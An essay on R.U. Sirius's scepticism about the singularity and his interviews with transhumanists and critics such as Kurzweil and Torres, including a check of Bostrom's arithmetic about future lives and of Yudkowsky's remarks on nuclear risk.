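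In his introduction, Sirius promised to poll *Mindplex* readers and veteran transhumanists about the bundle, but he doesn't seem to have published any results. An older IEET survey of more than 400 of its readers gives some idea of the variety. According to Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, while a quarter supported only transhumanism. The survey also found that 48% called themselves technoprogressive, and almost all of these also chose left-wing labels. The results support Sirius's claim that humane transhumanists exist, but the respondents were volunteers from the readership of a left-leaning institute, not a sample of the people who fund AI companies.

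*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a longer reply to the thesis by the writer Ozy Brennan, accepts that the label helps outsiders follow arguments in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share a belief in elections that a medieval peasant would notice. Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a shared creed. An effective altruist, for example, may fear advanced AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

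### Bostrom's calculation about future lives

Sirius's introduction quotes Torres on a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that if there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

The expected value is the number of lives multiplied by the chance that they are possible and by the reduction in risk. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-20, so the sum is:

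10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

A hundred billion times a billion is only 10^20, which is ten billion times too small. Torres copied the figures correctly from Bostrom's paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which contains the same mismatch. The arithmetic is right in a more cautious calculation in that paper. With 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million (10^8) lives.

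Correcting the error makes Bostrom's conclusion more extreme. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same 10^-20 reduction in risk saves less than a ten-billionth of one life, so almost all the value comes from people who may never exist. The conclusion also depends on knowing that an action lowers the risk by that tiny amount and doesn't raise it.

Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements usually treat such arguments as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who work on AI risk think the danger is large and near. They don't need astronomical numbers, because a 1% chance that AI kills everyone already means 80 million expected deaths among the living. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, chiefly how dangerous AI is. That is mostly right about which dangers to work on, but counting future people still affects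 how much harm someone might accept to reduce those dangers. Cutting the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% saves eight million present lives in expectation. Someone who counts only the living would have no reason to sacrifice more lives than that, but simply adding in Bostrom's future lives could justify almost any sacrifice.

### Yudkowsky and nuclear war

Sirius told Torres that Yudkowsky had talked of "risking nuclear war and sacrificing most life on the planet" to stop AI from arriving too soon. Since Yudkowsky might well die in the war, Sirius wondered whether this was selfless and whether he loved the "blissful future humans" that much.

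The first half of the paraphrase is accurate. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to be ready to bomb a rogue data centre, and nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described his position almost as strongly as Sirius did. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional airstrikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he opposed using nuclear weapons first.

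Yudkowsky didn't propose sacrificing most life in the essay. Sirius may have been thinking of a tweet. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to form a viable breeding population, with room to spare. He deleted the tweet because he feared people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. The tweet ended with a hope of reaching the stars someday, which fits the motive Sirius gave him. In the essay, though, his reason was that AI would kill everyone now alive, including children, which is alarming even to someone who doesn't care about future people.

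Brennan adds that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, but Brennan doubts anyone could enforce one without some threat of force.

### Torres's doubts about the singularity

Goertzel had supplied a question for the interview, asking whether the singularity would happen and, if so, whether it would be in 2035 or 2050. Torres thought it probably wouldn't, and offered to bet against Kurzweil's date of 2045. They were very sceptical of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and thought climate change might wreck the societies that were supposed to build AGI. They asked, "How are we gonna host conferences on AI" in such weather? Sirius mentioned Kurzweil's claim that technological progress had continued through two world wars, but agreed that climate change was different. He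 also pointed out that people were still driving to the shops, and suggested it might be enough if researchers could get to their laboratories for another ten or twenty years.

When Surfdaddy Orca raised the climate worry in 2009, Kurzweil replied that solar energy was doubling every two years and needed only eight more doublings to meet all the world's energy needs. The trend was real, but he was much too confident in extending it. Eight doublings would have taken until about 2025, when solar power still supplied only a small share of the world's energy.

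Torres also saw "no obvious path" from language models such as ChatGPT to AGI. By late 2026, agents built on language models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These systems can't yet do everything a human researcher can, but they were developed from the models Torres was discussing, and the path is much easier to see than it was in 2023.

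## How sceptical was Sirius himself, and how did it shape his questions?

Sirius thought the singularity was unlikely, and had said so a year before his podcasts began. In May 2004, Boing Boing's *Interview with RU Sirius* quoted his answers to a transhumanist magazine. "I don't embrace any belief systems," he said. "I'm a fuzzy believer." He believed each idea to some degree instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, and he gave figures for how far he believed six of them.

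| Idea | How far he believed it |
|---|---|
| Humans will live beyond their present biological limits | 95% |
| This will work out well socially and politically | 50% |
| People will gain precise control over their minds and moods | 95% |
| The future of most of humanity is bleak | 60% |
| Something very much like the singularity will happen | 10% |
| It will happen in his lifetime | 1% |

Sirius was almost certain of two transhumanist hopes but thought a third would probably never come true, whereas people who adopt a belief system tend to accept its ideas as a set. He also doubted that most people would do well even if the technology worked. He put the chance of longer lives at 95% and of a bleak future for most of humanity at 60%, which implies at least a 55% chance of both. He was talking off the cuff, so that figure is only a rough guide, but he often said later that he trusted politics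 less than science.

A ten per cent chance is high for an event whose consequences, according to Vinge, nobody can foresee, and someone worried about existential risk would start preparing for it. Sirius instead took the figure as a reason not to be a believer, which may be why he didn't press Kurzweil on unfriendly AI in 2009.

### Why he distrusted predictions

Sirius explained his doubts in Reality Sandwich's *Future Mutations*, an interview about his book *True Mutations*. He disliked the "gospel of inevitability" in Kurzweil's timelines and saw no reason to assume that faster processors would produce intelligence. He said machines might surprise everyone but would more likely disappoint. His doubt about processors was reasonable at the time, although computing power turned out to matter a great deal once researchers knew how to train large neural networks.

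He also doubted Vinge's idea that smarter machines would change everything beyond our understanding, because he thought people could make almost anything banal. He pointed out that the transhuman era had so far produced athletes on steroids and housewives holding botox parties.

This attitude came largely from Robert Anton Wilson, a novelist and philosopher who taught that "the universe contains a maybe." Sirius also often thought of Wilson's saying "The prover proves what the thinker thinks", meaning that people find evidence for whatever they already believe. He still thought facts mattered. He argued that a pragmatist has to notice when new information contradicts a plan, so "certainty is the enemy of pragmatism."

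Despite all this, he liked transhumanism. He described it as a project to hack the body and brain so they can do things they can't do now. He expected AI and nanotechnology to relieve scarcity and illness, but thought people would probably lose privacy in exchange. He could imagine a permissive society, "pampered by machines", that would instantly correct the brain of anyone who broke one of its few taboos. But he admitted that he was more interested in how exciting all this was than in whether it was socially responsible.

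Sirius discussed the singularity again with Nikola Danaylov in May 2011. The notes published with the recording, *R.U. Sirius* (Danaylov, 2011), list the topics but not Sirius's answers. Another post by Danaylov, *R.U. Sirius* (Socrates, 2011), published under the name Socrates, includes an essay by the researcher Nikki Olson that quotes Sirius on how transhumanists had changed. He said that the *Mondo 2000* crowd had wanted to live "more intensely, more aesthetically, more hilariously", while transhumanists now paid more attention to their health. Olson later added a correction because Sirius had also said that the extropians were already taking nutrients in the early 1990s.

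### The 2012 Singularity Summit

Sirius spent an afternoon at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012. In an essay that IEET published, he describes going home and watching *I'm Still Here*, a film in which Joaquin Phoenix pretends to give up acting for rap. At bedtime he realised that he couldn't remember anything he had heard at the Summit.

He called the essay "Steal This Singularity", after *Steal This Book*, the Yippie Abbie Hoffman's 1971 manual for living on free things. The first of its two complaints is political. Sirius didn't want big capital or authoritarian government to dominate a future transformed by technology. He thought preventing this would take deliberate programming and activism, because the technology didn't guarantee a good result.

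His second complaint was about culture. He had noticed no role for artists at the Summit, and sex seemed almost unmentionable there. He feared that a "programming/engineering monkey-mind" would impose its limited idea of humanity on everyone. He expected room for many ways of living, from online communities devoted to rationality to a permanent Burning Man, if technology only produced tools that amplify people. But if it produced a vastly superior intelligence, he wasn't sure that pranks, ecstatic dancing or people like Salvador Dalí would survive, even if humans merged with that intelligence.

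This resembles the problem of giving a machine good goals, since its makers might leave out something people value. Sirius treated it as a quarrel with engineers' taste and didn't connect it to AI safety. In a later addendum on Mondo 2000, he said "Steal This Singularity" had almost nothing to do with AIs smarter than people, and that he just liked the name.

Kurzweil's own website, The Kurzweil Library, also carried the essay as *Steal This Singularity*. Sirius returned to the theme in Mondo 2000's *Steal This Singularity Part 3*, where he recalls a transhumanist meeting in the back room of a Pizza Hut in 2008. The speaker promised the fifteen or twenty people there immortality and a large piece of the galaxy each. He expected almost everything to change except compound interest, and spent most of the talk on how customers of a cryonics company, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving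 them, could return to a healthy bank balance.

### *Transcendence*

Sirius and Jay Cornell published an encyclopedia of transhumanism and the singularity in 2015. In io9's *An Irreverent Guide To Transhumanism And The Singularity*, Sirius described himself as trying to be "both court jester and diplomat" among transhumanism's factions. He said he was agnostic about the singularity, and that people who were sure it would happen probably had much the same character as people who were sure it wouldn't.

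Sirius told Gillespie, in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity*, that Vinge's singularity might happen but that he wasn't particularly a believer. He expected AI to develop differently from the human mind and end up "more like our tool and less like our mind-children", though he added that he could be very wrong. He told io9 that he doubted AGI would exceed human intelligence this century in any way people could discuss meaningfully, because it would be so different from ours. Today's systems have uneven abilities, which makes such comparisons awkward, but they already outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work.

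When io9 asked why prominent thinkers had begun to call superintelligence an existential threat, Sirius replied that the people worrying were mainly "pretty well off" and that most people had more immediate threats to deal with. That may explain who had time to worry about AI, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

Sirius told Gillespie that the great danger was failing to develop things, such as cleaner energy, that would give people less reason to fight over resources. He still hoped robots would free people from flipping burgers and doing accounts, but thought political and economic questions had to be settled first. He also found it ironic that people who thought the singularity would be millions of times beyond human understanding were sure what its politics would be.

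### Chatbots and money

The hope that machines would do the boring work went back to the 1960s, when Sirius heard it from the Yippies and from the Diggers, an anarchist group that gave away food. Early in 2023 the podcaster KMO pointed out that AI had instead begun to write poems and paint pictures, while people still did most of the dangerous and repetitive work. Sirius blamed investors, who had invested heavily in the internet since the late 1990s and neglected physical production. He called this "the wrong direction for saving human beings". Investment is part of the explanation, but the internet also supplied enormous amounts of text and pictures for training AI, and no comparable data existed for teaching a robot to clean a kitchen.

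He also told KMO that a singularity had already happened when billions of people went online, and that nobody could understand what this had done to them or predict what would come next. His version has the unpredictability of Vinge's singularity without the superhuman minds that were supposed to cause it.

In *AIMania*, an April column for *Mindplex*, Sirius (2023) dismissed the alarm about powerful AI as hype and suggested keeping Yudkowsky away from fissionable materials. He thought chatbots weren't very good but offered cheap new ways to deceive people and might be enough to push fragile societies into collapse. He was right to worry about fraud. His claim that AI wasn't too powerful applied to the systems of early 2023 and didn't help readers judge the much stronger ones that followed.

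The column also discusses the proactionary principle of Max More, a founder of the extropian movement. Under the better-known precautionary principle, people should be cautious when a new technology might cause harm, but Max More wanted them to also count the harm of not having the technology. Sirius found this reasonable but didn't share More's general trust in markets. He thought the profit motive was probably the main reason for caution, and wrote that "'Don't be evil' doesn't scale," mocking Google's old motto.

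His last long discussion of AI in this sequence is The Tonearm's *R.U. Sirius* (2024). He defended ChatGPT as "remix culture, just like we always did", rather than theft from writers and artists, but he accepted their objections to big companies making money from it. When the host quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's remark that AI is just another interface to capitalism, Sirius answered, "That's true." He said optimism about technology had been possible until the Arab Spring collapsed. He still liked using AI and preferred to stay ambiguous about technology, though he was gloomy about the world as a whole.

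By then a stroke and heart surgery had led him to give up most of his essay writing for songs. In a 2025 announcement that doesn't mention AI, Mondo 2000 advertised a June concert by his band as a way to stir opposition to the state of the nation, and complained that "MAGA and Musky DOGE depredations" had cost the venue its funding.

Over twenty years, Sirius's doubts about the singularity hardly changed, and neither did his liking for enhancement or his wish for machines to do drudgery. But he talked more and more about who owned the technology.

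### What he asked, and what he let pass

Sirius's doubts and questions were mostly about people. He talked to Rucker about government surveillance and asked Torres about useful kinds of AI. He already had a technical objection to Kurzweil's forecasts when the two met in 2009, but he didn't raise it.

Sirius often raised criticism by repeating someone else's joke, as when he asked Kurzweil about the "Rapture of the Nerds". The joke was a friendly way to raise a hostile point, but it was easy to deflect, and Kurzweil replied with a story about cave dwellers. A harder question to answer would have been which failed prediction would make him abandon his prediction for 2045.

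Sirius missed another chance to challenge Kurzweil in the same interview, when Kurzweil rejected happiness as a goal. Sirius had a good reply but didn't publish it until the Summit essay three years later, where he wrote that billions of people pursuing western ambitions with singularitarian technology would probably be scarier than most of them living "in an opiated haze." In the interview, he could have asked Kurzweil how a world of such ambitious people would avoid conflict.

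Sirius pressed harder when he knew a counterexample. Torres conceded a point when Sirius cited Goertzel. He used a similar method in *H+* in 2012 with the novelist Charlie Stross, a frequent critic of transhumanism. Sirius recalled to io9 that he had quoted Stross's wish for cures for ageing and "unlimited life prolongation", and told him that this still put him in the transhumanist camp.

That argument works only if wanting the treatments is enough to make someone a transhumanist. Stross could want them without joining the movement, whose members he had earlier called "socially dysfunctional libertarians". Sirius explained the problem himself in io9's *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill* in 2008. His friend Ramez Naam argued that anyone who wears glasses is a transhumanist, so he rejected the label as banal.

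Sirius was less careful with technical and factual claims. In his introduction to the Torres interview, he repeated Bostrom's faulty sum about future lives without checking it. In *AIMania*, he had distinguished Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war from the public impression that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb any country with advanced AI. Later that year, he exaggerated Yudkowsky's position himself when talking to Torres.

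### Friends and employers

The best case for Sirius's style is that people relaxed. He told KMO that three regulars on his podcasts would chat among themselves before bringing on a guest, and that everyone talked very loosely about culture and politics. Rucker might have answered a stern interviewer with a long defence of telepathy, but Sirius's teasing got him to admit that he didn't have to be responsible. That admission helps listeners judge how seriously to take his forecasts.

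The same friendliness makes the interviews unreliable tests of an argument. A listener could learn what Kurzweil hoped for and what Torres feared, but would need other sources to judge whether their claims were sound. Sirius told The Tonearm that his irony was a reflex and "a distancing mechanism", though useful for teasing people who took themselves too seriously.

He also worked for people with a stake in the subject. Asked in 2008 why *H+* stressed how exciting the future would be instead of its dangers, he told io9, "Humanity+ hired me to emphasize transhumanism." He said that if Jamais Cascio had hired him to edit a magazine about coming crises, people would be asking why he was so pessimistic. In 2024 he told The Tonearm he thought Humanity+ had received money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. He said people with expensive projects accept a billionaire's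 help because the projects won't happen otherwise, and "It all turns out to be part of the problem."

These ties affected which subjects he covered, but they didn't keep criticism out. Goertzel's magazine, *Mindplex*, published Torres's attack on the movement and then a reply, *Against Contractionism*, by David Wood, a former smartphone executive who calls himself a transhumanist but not a longtermist. Wood recalls wondering whether *Mindplex* had "gone to Crazy Town". He says that in his experience few people in Silicon Valley make daily decisions by thinking about distant generations. Sirius had raised much the same objection with Torres during the interview.
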